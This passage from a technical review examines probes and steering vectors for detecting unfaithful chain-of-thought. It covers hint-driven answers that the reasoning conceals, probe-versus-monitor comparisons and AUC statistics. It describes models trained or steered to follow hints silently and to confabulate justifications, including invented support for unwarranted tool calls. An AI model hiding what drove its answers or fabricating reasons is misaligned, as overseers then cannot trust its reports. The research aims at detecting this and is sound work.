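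Another control is to delete the hint from the prompt before recording activations. Angdembay and colleagues gave models hints towards the correct answers to maths problems the models had previously answered wrongly. They kept responses that switched to the correct answer without mentioning the hint, and compared them with correct answers the model had given without any hint. They then ran the model over each finished response with the hint deleted from the prompt and recorded the activations at the end. The probe could not rely on a comparison between the hint and the model's own answer, because the hint was gone. Nor could it rely on correctness, since both groups had correct answers.

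| AUC for detecting hint-driven answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the response | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Probe on the question alone | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Simple features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Trained text classifier | 0.611 | 0.751 |

Linear probes beat the best baseline by only about 0.08 for Qwen and 0.11 for Llama, so much of their success could come from the difficulty of the question or the wording of the response. Difficulty is a confound because the hint-driven answers come from questions the model had failed, while the others come from questions it had solved.

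Many of the failures were also due to chance. Angdembay and colleagues sampled responses with some randomness, and when they asked the failed questions again without a hint, the model solved 59% of them. So some answers labeled "hint-driven" would probably have been correct without the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin avoid this randomness by using greedy decoding.

None of these controls tests whether a probe detects the misreport itself. That requires comparing hint-driven answers that conceal the hint with hint-driven answers that admit it. A probe that detected only the hint's influence would score 0.5 on this comparison, while one that detected concealment would score higher. Mirtaheri and Belkin cannot make this comparison with their probes because they remove the admissions before training.

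Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained linear probes to predict whether a response mentions a hint. They included responses whether or not the hint had changed the answer, so their probes target only the mention. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 on MMLU, depending on the model and the hint, but only from 0.61 to 0.70 on the harder GPQA questions. They chose the best layer on the test set, which had 129 to 165 responses per setting. If 40 independent layers had no signal, the best AUC among them would average about 0.60 on about 150 evenly split responses, so the lower GPQA scores are weak evidence of a signal.

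Whether a model mentions a hint can also depend on chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) samples multiple responses to the same hinted prompt. With 16 responses and a hint from a professor, the chance that at least one acknowledged the hint was close to 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B, but below 0.5 for two other models. For metadata hints, extra samples made little difference. The paper concludes that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. That reading is generous when the omitted hint decided the answer. The sampling result matters for probes either way, because an early probe cannot distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

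A researcher could also make the missing comparison by sampling one prompt repeatedly and collecting responses that all follow the hint but only sometimes mention relying on it. The question, hint and answer would be identical across these responses. The probe would have to read activations from before the first mention of the hint, since a later probe could succeed by detecting the mention in the text.

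A probe for rationalization should work on types of hint absent from its training data. A probe trained on expert opinions might have learned how the model represents experts, in which case it would fail on metadata tags. Mirtaheri and Belkin train and test each probe on the same type of hint. When Nguyen and colleagues pooled several hint types or datasets, their probes for whether the model mentions the hint scored only about 0.57 to 0.60. A strong shared direction should have produced a higher score, although pooling doesn't test a probe on an unseen type.

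Angdembay and colleagues tested a more distant transfer, using probes trained on hint-driven maths answers to predict the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench. For Llama, the probes separated faithful from unfaithful wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.616 across layers (*p* = 0.017). A probe trained on the questions alone scored 0.413, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the transfer. For Qwen, the average was 0.484, no better than chance. However, Qwen probes trained on hint-driven answers to logic questions did transfer in a more exploratory test.

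They also built a set of rationalizations by telling models to justify a given answer. Probes could detect these in all seven models, but in Llama and Qwen the probes did not transfer to the human labels. So a probe's success at detecting requested rationalizations may be weak evidence that it can detect unprompted ones.

### Whether probes add anything to reading the text

Mirtaheri and Belkin's late probes beat their text monitor, GPT-5-nano, but the comparison favoured the probes. They were trained on labelled examples of the same hint type and dataset, while the monitor had only a description of the task. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, and its instructions did not ask it to answer the question itself, which could have helped it spot hint-driven errors. A fairer comparison would add a trained text classifier and a stronger monitor.

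The benchmark by Ivanova and colleagues includes both, with GPT-5.2 as the monitor, and tests every method on a second domain. Each method's score is the share of positive cases it detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears, so random guessing gives 0.25. For the two hint tasks, they adjust the share of positive cases detected to account for responses that would have agreed with the hint anyway.

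The first test on the professor task used the kind of question the methods were trained or tuned on, mostly moral dilemmas. The monitor scored 0.77, the linear probe 0.66, the text classifier 0.65 and the attention probe 0.60. The second test used a new domain, PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks. The attention probe scored highest on it, at 0.67, while the monitor without examples fell to 0.46 and the text classifier to 0.40. The linear probe declined moderately. However, the PIQA test has 1,196 responses to only 20 questions, so a few unusual questions could have changed the ranking.

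On the sycophancy task, the linear probe scored 0.809 on new Reddit posts, about the same as a monitor given a few labelled examples (0.825). When the task changed to detecting sarcasm, both probes and monitors fell to around chance, and the text classifier lost least. AUC fell less, which suggests that the methods could still rank responses to some extent but their cut-offs no longer suited the data. This is still a practical failure, because a deployed detector needs a cut-off.

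In the familiar domain, probes did not beat a strong monitor on either hint task. This makes it more likely that the late probes' lead over GPT-5-nano is partly due to that monitor's weakness, though the models and hints also differ. The attention probe's result on PIQA is the best evidence here that activations can help when the subject changes, but it did not repeat on sarcasm.

A later conference version of the benchmark, *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, also found no method that was best on every task. Human reviewers and monitors with optimized prompts often did no better than chance. A combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. The tasks are not typical, because the benchmark deliberately favours cases where reading the chain of thought fails. An earlier version, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, notes that running a language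 model on the chain of thought is often enough for simpler detection tasks.

A probe can be less accurate than a monitor and still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Angdembay and colleagues tested this on 144 wrong answers from Llama in FaithCoT-Bench. Their monitor, GPT-4o-mini, detected unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers with an AUC of 0.830 across all the models in the set, but its AUC fell to 0.679 on wrong answers. On Llama's wrong answers, the probe's scores were almost uncorrelated with the monitor's (0.05), and combining the two gave a modest but statistically significant improvement over the monitor alone. This is direct evidence that a probe can add information to this monitor, but it comes from one small set of responses, and a strong text classifier trained on the same labels might have added as much.

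Josh Engels, who co-wrote the benchmark, thinks that a language model is usually better than a probe for classification, but that probes can be preferable when speed and cost matter. The early probe is attractive on both counts because it can flag a prompt before the model generates any reasoning tokens. Chain-of-thought monitoring is not applicable at that stage, as Mirtaheri and Belkin say, but a second model could still read the prompt, answer the question with the hint removed, and flag the prompt if the hint disagreed with its answer. Whenever the two models would give the same answer without a hint, this method would detect the conflict exactly, so an early probe should have to beat this baseline.

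## Testing whether a direction causes the rationalized answer

A probe may detect hint-driven answers using a feature of the activations that plays no part in producing those answers. Researchers can check this by changing the activations in several ways, but only one directly tests whether a hint affects the answer through the probe's direction.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let *x* be the activation at one layer and token, and let *u* be a direction scaled to length 1. The component of *x* along *u* is the number *u · x*. A researcher can:

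1. add a multiple of the direction, which gives *x* + *αu*;
2. remove the component, which gives *x* − (*u · x*)*u*;
3. set the component to its value under another prompt, which gives *x* + (*u · x*′ − *u · x*)*u*.

Here *α* is the strength of the push, and *x*′ is the activation at the matching token of another prompt, such as the last token of the same question without its hint.

Suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (5, 5) with the hint and (1, 3) without it. The components along *u* are then 7 and 3.

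| Change to the hinted activation | Result | Component along *u* |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | 7 |
| Add 2*u* | (6.2, 6.6) | 9 |
| Remove the component | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Set it to the no-hint value | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 |

All three changes leave the rest of the activation alone. Addition sets the component to whatever value the researcher chooses, here 9, which is larger than either prompt produces. Removal sets it to zero, which neither prompt produces either, although zero sounds neutral. Only the last change uses a value that the model produces when the hint is absent.

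### Erasing a concept

The direction that best separates two classes may not be the best one to remove, because the label may still be readable along other directions. In the earlier example with four yes-or-no questions, the activations were (5, 1) and (1, 3) for Yes, and (3, 0) and (−1, 2) for No. The direction *v* = (1, 2) separated the classes perfectly, but if we remove the component along *v*, a probe on what remains still has an AUC of 0.75. If we instead remove the component along *w* = (2, 1), the difference of means, each Yes activation becomes identical to a No activation and the AUC falls to 0.5.

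Linear concept erasure aims to remove everything a linear probe could use to detect a concept. In amnesic probing, a researcher trains a linear classifier, removes its direction from the activations, trains another on what remains, and continues until the classifiers do no better than chance. The researcher then runs the rest of the model on the altered activations. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions, because removing many directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode.

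LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, does the job in one step. It relies on the fact that logistic regression and least squares can do no better than a constant prediction when the classes have the same average activation. For a label with two values, let *δ* be the difference between the class averages, *μ* the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. The erased activation is

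*r*(*x*) = *x* − [(Σ⁻¹*δ*) · (*x* − *μ*) / (Σ⁻¹*δ*) · *δ*] *δ*.

In the four-question example, Σ⁻¹*δ* points along *v*, the better probe, and *δ* is *w*, the difference of means. LEACE therefore measures the label along *v* and subtracts along *w*. One Yes and one No activation both move to (4, 0.5), and the other two both move to (0, 2.5), each a distance of only about 1.1. Among formulas of this kind, LEACE moves the activations the smallest average squared distance.

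If the answer stays the same after erasure, it didn't depend on the linearly readable information at that layer and token. If the answer changes, it may have depended on that information, or the erasure may have removed something else that lay along the same direction. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports an example in Llama 3.1 8B, where erasing a mean-difference direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Random erasures did not reproduce the drop. The paper interprets this as a sign that information about the model's failures overlaps with computation that the task requires.

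### Direct and indirect effects of a hint

A test of whether a component mediates the hint's effect on the answer has to vary only the hint and the component, then record the answer. Adding or erasing a direction does not vary the hint, so neither intervention tests mediation by itself.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentions them. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without, so the hints' total effect on accuracy was 60 points. Suppose a researcher finds a candidate direction in this model and sets the activations' component along it to a chosen value. In the table, the 38% and 98% come from the paper, and the other two figures are invented.

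| | Component at its no-hint value | Component at its hint value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 38% | 62% |
| Prompt with the hint | 55% | 98% |

Let *Y*(*h*, *z*) be the accuracy when the prompt has hint status *h* and the component has the value it takes under hint status *z*, with 1 for a hint and 0 for none. Then

- total effect = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0) = 60 points;
- indirect effect = *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(1, 0) = 43 points;
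- direct effect = *Y*(1, 0) − *Y*(0, 0) = 17 points.

The direct effect is the part of the hint's effect that does not pass through the direction, so on these figures the direction mediates most of the hint's total effect.

One can also insert the hint's value into a prompt that has no hint. Here that raises accuracy by 24 points, less than the indirect effect of 43 points. This could happen if the direction represented something like "follow the hint", which would have little effect without a hint. Researchers should therefore report which of the two comparisons they made.

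Neither steering nor erasure can fill in this table. Steering doesn't show how far the hint itself moves the component, and erasure sets the component to a value that belongs to neither column.

The result also depends on the tokens at which the researcher sets the component. If the researcher sets it only at the last token of the prompt, the model can still attend to the hint at every later token. Any influence of the hint that enters during the reasoning would then count as part of the direct effect, even if it used the same direction. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that influence often enters this way.

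Changing the activation along a probe direction can also change the answer when the hint does not act through that direction. Suppose a hint changes an activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0), but later layers use only the second number. A probe direction halfway between the two axes would detect the hint. Setting the component along that direction to its value with the hint turns (0, 0) into (1, 1), which changes the second number and perhaps the answer. Replacing the whole activation with (2, 0) would have no effect, because the hint does not change the second number. Researchers can guard against such false positives by running both tests. If changing one direction has more effect than replacing the whole activation, the hint probably does not normally affect the answer through that direction.

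The steering studies below all add a direction, rather than setting a component to the value it has when the prompt contains no hint. Their results are therefore evidence about whether the model responds to the direction, and only indirectly about whether a hint works through it.

### Steering along the answer direction

Cox and colleagues steered their five instruction-tuned models along the directions that had predicted the models' Yes or No answers before the reasoning. They chose the layer with the highest test AUC for each model and task. At that layer, they changed the activation at every token after the prompt:

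*x*ₜ → *x*ₜ + *αw*.

Positive values of *α* push the model towards Yes and negative values towards No. The experiment used questions that the model had answered correctly and steered it towards the wrong answer, at strengths from 0 to 20 in steps of 2.

The vector *w* is the raw difference between the average Yes and No activations, so a strength of 1 shifts an activation by the distance between a typical No and a typical Yes. The experiment's smallest shift is twice that distance, and its largest is twenty times. On tasks where the two classes barely overlap, even the smallest shift probably moves the component along *w* beyond its usual range.

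As a control, they steered the model on 50 random test questions, using a different random direction for each, orthogonal to *w* and of the same length. The model had answered some of these questions wrongly. It was probably less certain on those, which would raise the control's flip rate and make the probe direction's effect look somewhat smaller by comparison.

Steering along the probe direction flipped more answers than steering along random directions, the control, for every model and task. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions affected them less. The control's flip rate tended to level off around 50%. Cox and colleagues point out that a model too damaged to reason would guess and get half of two-choice questions wrong.

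A flip rate of 50% is not enough to show that steering changed anything specific to the answer. The rate depends on the steering strength, the task and the model, so a single figure means little without the matching control. The study's first version, *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (March 2026), claimed in its abstract that steering flips answers "in over 50% of cases". The current version is more cautious. It concludes that the direction is causal, meaningful and relevant to the answer, but leaves open whether steering edits a pre-committed answer.

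Strong steering also garbles the text. Cox and colleagues count only responses from which they can extract an answer, drop any setting with fewer than 20 of these, and stop increasing the strength once none remain. Most of the sweeps ended early for this reason, often before reaching a strength of 20. Excluding the unreadable responses can also make steering look more effective than it is. If 70 of 100 responses were unreadable and 24 of the other 30 had flipped, the flip rate would be 80%, although only 24% of all responses gave the opposite answer.

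The layer may not have been the best one for steering. Nguyen and colleagues also steered at the layer where a probe scored highest, in their case a probe for whether the response mentions a hint. Across four kinds of hint on GPQA, the probe's AUC was unrelated to how well steering worked.

### What the steered models wrote

Cox and colleagues studied how a model explains an answer that steering has imposed on it. They gave GPT-5-mini up to 50 flipped responses from each setting and asked whether the reasoning contained a false statement and whether the conclusion followed from that reasoning.

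In a pattern called confabulation, the model states something false that implies the wrong answer. In one question about a golf tournament, Mya finished below Ada and Mel finished above Ada, and the model had to judge whether it was plausible that Ada finished first. When steered, Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel" and concluded that Ada had beaten both.

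In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. For example, Gemma 2 2B had to judge the statement that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. It correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest and papayas cost more, but then answered that the statement was implausible.

Responses with both faults went into a third category, hallucination. To check the judge, Cox and colleagues had it classify 200 responses a second time. It gave the same label to 81.5% of them.

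| First label | Responses | Same label the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 47 | 34 |
| Non-entailment | 40 | 29 |
| Hallucination | 108 | 98 |
| Sound reasoning | 5 | 2 |

More than half of these flipped responses were hallucinations, which are poor evidence that a model was building a case for an answer. When the judge reread the confabulations and non-entailments, it relabeled about 28% of each, nearly always as hallucinations. It never relabeled a confabulation as a non-entailment or the reverse, so it could distinguish these two from each other more reliably than from general incoherence.

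A judge can be consistent without being accurate. When asked whether "telling on people" is appropriate, a steered model described it as whistleblowing and approved of it. The judge labeled this confabulation on the ground that telling on someone usually concerns minor matters, but a person might consider the answer a generous reading of a vague question.

Cox and colleagues use the confabulations to argue that steering did not simply break the models' reasoning, since only certain falsehoods would make a particular conclusion follow. The argument is persuasive for elaborate confabulations but less so for the golf example. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67.6% of the logic questions correctly without steering, and may well make such slips without it. Running the judge on the wrong answers each model gives without steering would show how much confabulation to expect at baseline.

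A confabulated explanation may still be faithful. Steering towards "plausible" might cause the model to recall something false and then reason from it to an answer. The explanation would then contain a factual error but accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

### Did the steering push the answer directly?

The steering stayed on while the model wrote its final answer, so it could have changed the answer directly, without the reasoning playing any role. That would probably produce non-entailment, with sound reasoning followed by an unrelated conclusion.

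Cox and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity about where the steering acts, but argue that it doesn't undermine their view of what the direction represents. They estimated the direction only from activations before the reasoning, and in confabulations, steering with it changed the content of the reasoning as well as the answer. They also multiplied the directions by the matrix that turns activations into token scores, to see which words each direction makes more likely. Many of the results were gibberish, but others fitted the task, such as "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for social behaviour.

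The reply supports the claim that the direction carries meaning related to the answer, but it does not show that the steered answer came from an earlier commitment. A direction meaning "inappropriate" could influence the reasoning, the final answer or both. The models answered with a letter and the order of the options was random, so steering cannot have succeeded just by favouring the letter A. But it could have introduced a "No" at the last moment, which later layers then converted into the corresponding letter.

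Another limitation is that the steering began after the last token of the prompt, so it never changed the activation from which the probe had read the early answer. The model could still use that activation throughout, so the experiment in effect added a competing signal to later tokens without removing the original answer.

Cox and colleagues propose stopping the steering just before the phrase that introduces the answer. This would remove the steering's direct effect on the answer, but the final tokens could still attend to the steered activations of earlier tokens. Separating the direct effect from the effect through attention takes three runs.

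| Reasoning text | Where the steering acts | Route to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Written under steering | Nowhere; an unsteered model reads the text and answers | The text alone |
| Written under steering | Reasoning tokens only | The text and the steered activations |
| Written without steering | Answer tokens only | A direct push |

If the last run flips as many answers as steering everywhere, steering's direct effect on the answer is enough to explain the result. If the first run does, the written reasoning is enough, which would mean that the reasoning affects the answer even though steering had corrupted it. The most interesting outcome for studying post-hoc reasoning would be many flips in the second run and few in the other two. Steering would then have influenced the answer through the model's internal state during the reasoning, whether or not the text justified it.

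A test of the early answer would set the component at the last token of the prompt without editing any later token. Kudo and colleagues ran a similar test on their arithmetic puzzles, but replaced whole activations instead of a single component. They found that the early value affected the answer through the written reasoning. The same test on anachronisms or social judgments might give a different result, since models answer those well without reasoning.

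### Decisions to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues applied a similar method to reasoning models deciding whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service. They averaged the activations at the last point before the reasoning began, separately for responses that called a tool and those that didn't, and took the difference between the two averages. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the model processed the prompt and generated its response.

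The experiment used 100 held-out cases in each direction on two benchmarks. In When2Call, the model must choose whether to call a tool, answer directly, request missing information or decline. The second benchmark combines parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), some with a suitable tool and some without. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the greatest strength.

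| Model | Benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3 4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The 49% is slightly uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of response lengths counts 45 flips in the same setting.

The control was a direction that distinguishes true from false in a set of logic problems, with activations of similar size. It flipped no decisions. This usefully complements a random direction because it shows that a direction can encode meaningful information without changing the decision. The result also suggests that rerunning the model seldom changes the decision.

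Steering changed the model's action, and the effect was specific to the direction. However, as in Cox and colleagues' study, the steering stayed on until the model acted, so it may have pushed the action directly. One comparison suggests that a direct push does not fully explain the effect. The same steering induced tool calls in 62% of the When2Call cases when Qwen3 4B reasoned first, but in only 29% when it ran without its thinking mode. If the decision were fixed in advance and the reasoning merely justified it, reasoning should not make the decision so much easier to change. Either the steered text influenced the action, or the push built up over the many extra tokens.

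Reasoning also became longer on average when steering succeeded. In the cases where steering induced a call from Qwen on When2Call, the average rose from 420 to 735 tokens. But Qwen's unsteered reasoning was already longer in these cases than in those where steering failed, where it averaged 158 tokens. This difference in unsteered length appeared for both models, both benchmarks and both directions of steering, although it was negligible in one setting. Steering may therefore succeed mainly on decisions the model was already unsure about.

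To study the explanations, Esakkiraja and colleagues gave GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 pairs of responses, one with steering and one without. Each judge picked one of six descriptions of how the steered response differed. The two judges agreed on 62 to 93 of 100 pairs, depending on the setting. One of the descriptions is "confabulated support", where the model invents facts, default values or user wishes to justify its action. Another is "constraint override", where it mentions an obstacle and then dismisses it on weak grounds.

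One user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was for changing the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play music. With steering, it noted the same limitation, reasoned that the user might want the song, and set the volume to 100.

Among the flips on which both judges agreed, 156 of 161 induced tool calls involved confabulated support or constraint override, compared with only 4 of 88 suppressed calls. When steering suppressed a call, the output tended to show hesitation, a change of course or a smooth argument for the new decision. For instance, Qwen at first called the right tool when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Under steering, its output raised the lack of a named state as a concern and ended with a request for more details.

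The task probably explains much of this asymmetry. A model that calls a tool when none is suitable, or when the user has left out a necessary detail, has to invent something or ignore the problem, while a model that declines to call a tool does not. The judges also knew which response had been steered and in which direction, and this may have made them more likely to see rationalization.

Steering changed both the action and the content of the explanation. It is harder to say whether it made the explanation less honest, because a vector the researchers added caused the new decision, and there is no sign that the model could have reported this. The experiment shows that these models can produce a justification for a decision someone else has imposed. Showing that they do the same for their own early decisions would require finding similar justifications without steering.

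### A direction for correct options

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports a direction that tracks how strongly a model believes an answer option is correct. In models from three families, this signal appears in the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter after it. Steering with this direction makes the model confabulate a chain of thought supporting whichever option the researchers chose. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that required step-by-step mathematics.

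Steering at the answer options moved both the answer and the content of the explanation. This location is useful because the options come before the reasoning. Steering confined to the option tokens could not act directly on the final answer token, so any effect would have to pass through the model's later processing. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) supports the existence of a usable signal there, since its linear probes read, at the boundaries between options, whether each option is correct according to the model.

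A forum post, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, argues that this correctness signal cannot be the general mechanism because it cannot help in every format. If the options come before the question, for example, the activations at the options cannot reflect the question. The post reports evidence that models use a similar mechanism in formats where the signal could work and in formats where it could not. If so, steering along the correctness direction may change the answer through a mechanism that the model does not normally rely on.

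*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that such directions follow the model's probability distribution over answers, and that concepts such as correctness or safety appear only where their labels correspond to that distribution. Before the model generates text, the activation would reflect how concentrated the distribution is, and afterwards it would reflect which answers are more probable. A "correctness" direction might then make an option more likely without making the model represent it as true.

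When the teacher's remark moves a model's answer from 42 to 52, the correctness signal can help show whether the explanation is a rationalization. If the signal for 52 rises, the remark may have changed what the model treats as true, and the arithmetic that follows could be an honest attempt to support the new answer. If the signal still favours 42 while the model argues for 52, the explanation defends an answer that the model represents as wrong. Keeping the remark in the prompt but setting the signal to its value without the remark would show whether the remark changes the answer through that signal.

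### Steering the explanation and leaving the answer alone

The remaining studies target honesty directly by looking for a direction that makes a model mention a hint it would otherwise use silently. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports that linear steering recovers up to 46% of "monitorability", with collateral effects below 5%. Steering works about as well with examples that the model did not write. The recovery rate counts only responses that were unfaithful before steering, and the study separately reports responses that steering made worse.

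Nguyen and colleagues tested how far this generalizes on Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Each prompt contained a hint towards a wrong option, such as the opinion of a Stanford professor. Their main steering vector was the average activation in responses that mention the hint minus the average in those that don't. They scaled it to length 1, multiplied it by 5 and added it at each generated token.

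The measure is the net change, which is the number of responses that started mentioning the hint minus the number that stopped. It accounts for both because a push in any direction might make some responses start mentioning the hint and others stop. On GPQA with the professor hint, for example, 22% of Gemma 3 12B's responses gained a mention, but 16% lost one.

Steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in Gemma 3 12B, with the largest increase on MMLU. The table shows that model's rates before and after steering. "Hidden use" is the share of responses choosing the hinted option that did not mention the hint.

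| Gemma 3 12B | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint | Hidden use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, professor hint | 32% → 35% | 62% → 89% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA, four hints | 71% → 70% | 47% → 54% | 48% → 42% |

The answers hardly changed in favour of the hint, while the explanations disclosed it more often. Among the steering studies, this comes closest to connecting a direction with the misreport itself, since the hint apparently kept its influence. On MMLU, the vector made the explanations more honest, at least by this measure, and left the answers largely unchanged, although some did change, since accuracy fell by 7 points.

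The fall in hidden use on MMLU involves few responses. Before steering, about 10% of all responses followed the hint without mentioning it, and about 2% did afterwards. Each setting had 129 to 165 test questions, so the count fell from roughly 15 responses to 3.

The table implies that about 16 of the 27 points by which mentions rose came from responses that chose an option other than the hinted one, and about 11 from responses that chose the hinted option. A model that writes "the professor suggests B, but this is wrong" has disclosed the hint without following it, so it has no hinted answer to rationalize. If it mentions the professor only because of the steering, the hint might have played no part in its answer. Nguyen and colleagues raise this possibility and note that mentioning a hint is not the same as accurately describing its influence.

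The vectors seem to be fairly general. Four ways of building them raised mentions of the hint on MMLU by 24 to 28 points. One of these targeted no particular hint, only a sentence in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem. Vectors built from one kind of hint or one dataset also worked about as well on others as vectors built specifically for them. The direction may make the model disclose whatever influenced its answer, which would be good news, or it may make the model comment on any hint in the prompt. Either kind of direction would transfer equally well. To tell them apart, a researcher could steer the model on questions where deleting the hint doesn't change the answer, and check whether the model starts to claim that the hint persuaded it.

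## Why a probe or a steering test can fail when the effect exists

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for hint-driven answers and gets an AUC of 0.52, or steers along a direction and almost no answers change. The model may have no such direction, but neither result proves it. The probe result means only that one kind of probe, trained on one set of examples at one layer and token position, did not predict one set of labels better than its baseline. Likewise, the steering result means only that one intervention at one place did not change one outcome more than its control did. Ye and colleagues note that low probe accuracy can mean that the activations lack the information or that a linear probe cannot extract it. Low accuracy can also come from a small sample, bad labels or a poorly chosen token, and a researcher can check for each of these.

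### Too few examples

The AUC from a small test set is imprecise. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give its standard error as

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)}.

*A* is the true AUC, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. *Q*₁ is the chance that two random positives both score higher than a random negative, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. For planning, Hanley and McNeil use the approximations *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). Blume (2009), in *Bounding Sample Size Projections for the Area Under a ROC Curve*, warns that sample size projections are very sensitive to assumptions about the variance, so the ones below are rough.

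When the true AUC is 0.5, both *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are 1/3. With 50 test examples per class, the standard error is 0.058, so 95% of results fall within about 0.11 of 0.5. With 500 per class, they fall within about 0.04. A probe with a true AUC of 0.60 would look like chance about 60% of the time with 50 examples per class. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 130 per class, and a true AUC of 0.55 requires about 520.

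Rationalized answers are often rare, which makes the problem worse. If only 20 of 1,000 test answers are rationalized, the standard error at an AUC of 0.5 is 0.065, larger than with 50 answers of each kind. Collecting more honest answers hardly helps, because even with unlimited honest answers the standard error would stay above 0.064. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget had two unfaithful pairs out of 4,834, far too few to test a probe.

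The sample sizes so far are for beating chance, but a probe for rationalization should also beat a classifier that reads the text. Hanley and McNeil calculate that distinguishing an AUC of 0.75 from one of 0.70 with 80% power in a one-sided test takes 652 examples per class for each method. That figure assumes a separate test set for each method. Scoring the probe and the text classifier on the same answers allows a paired comparison, which is more powerful. The baseline's variability also matters. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) finds that a control with random labels and a control with random directions differ more in their spread than in their average.

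A small training set can do even more damage than a small test set. Consider an idealized model whose activations vary equally and independently along 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream. The two classes lie *d* = 2 standard deviations apart along one direction. A difference-of-means probe finds that direction only approximately, because it also picks up chance differences along all the others. If it trains on *n* examples per class in *D* dimensions, its AUC on new examples is about

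AUC = Φ[(*d*/√2) / √(1 + 2*D*/(*nd*²))],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Training examples per class | AUC on new examples |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 |

Real activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions, so the loss is usually smaller. The researcher can check this directly with a learning curve, refitting the probe on a quarter, half and all of the training data. If the AUC is still rising when the probe uses all the data, more data might turn the null result into a positive one.

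Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, measured how much data it takes to detect a known loss of information. They added random noise to word embeddings and tested whether a probe for verb tense did detectably worse. The comparison reached 80% power with 1,024 test examples when the noise variance was 0.1, but needed up to 16,384 when the variance was 0.03. They also derived training-set sizes from a worst-case bound in learning theory, but these can be far larger than necessary. For comparing the language model BERT with a corrupted copy, the bound gave sizes between about 17,000 and 50,000 training examples, although about 1,000 were enough.

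### Wrong labels

Labelling errors pull the AUC towards 0.5 even when the probe is good. Suppose that a share *α* of the answers labelled positive are really negative, and a share *β* of those labelled negative are really positive. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that

observed AUC = (1 − *α* − *β*) × AUC + (*α* + *β*)/2.

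If the classes are balanced and a share *e* of each has the wrong label, this becomes

observed AUC = 0.5 + (AUC − 0.5)(1 − 2*e*).

If 15% of the labels are wrong, a true AUC of 0.70 appears as 0.64. That drop roughly doubles the number of test examples needed for 80% power, from about 30 per class to about 65.

The same error rate does more harm when positives are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are rationalized and the labelling method gets 15% of each group wrong. It labels 85 rationalized answers and 135 honest ones as positive, so 61% of its positives are false. A true AUC of 0.70 then becomes a measured AUC of 0.57. Real labels can be this inaccurate. When a model sorted unfaithful question pairs for Arcuschin and colleagues, the researchers gave the same label to only 32% of the pairs it labelled as switched arguments. If the researchers' labels are right, a perfect detector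 of switched arguments would have an AUC of at most 0.66 against the model's labels.

These figures apply to wrong test labels. A researcher can estimate *α* and *β* by checking a random sample of labels from each group, and then correct the observed AUC. Menon and colleagues also show that wrong training labels don't change the best possible scoring rule, but that learning it takes more data.

The correction assumes that a mislabelled answer has the same kind of activation as other answers of its true class. In the experiments by Angdembay and colleagues, the model solved 59% of the questions it had previously failed when it was asked again without a hint. If 59% of the "hint-driven" labels were wrong for this reason, a probe that detected only the hint's influence could reach an AUC of at most about 0.70. Their linear probes reached 0.752 and 0.835. Either fewer labels were wrong, or the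 probes also used another difference between the groups, such as question difficulty. Labelling errors that correlate with such a difference can raise the AUC instead of lowering it.

### Signals that are not linear

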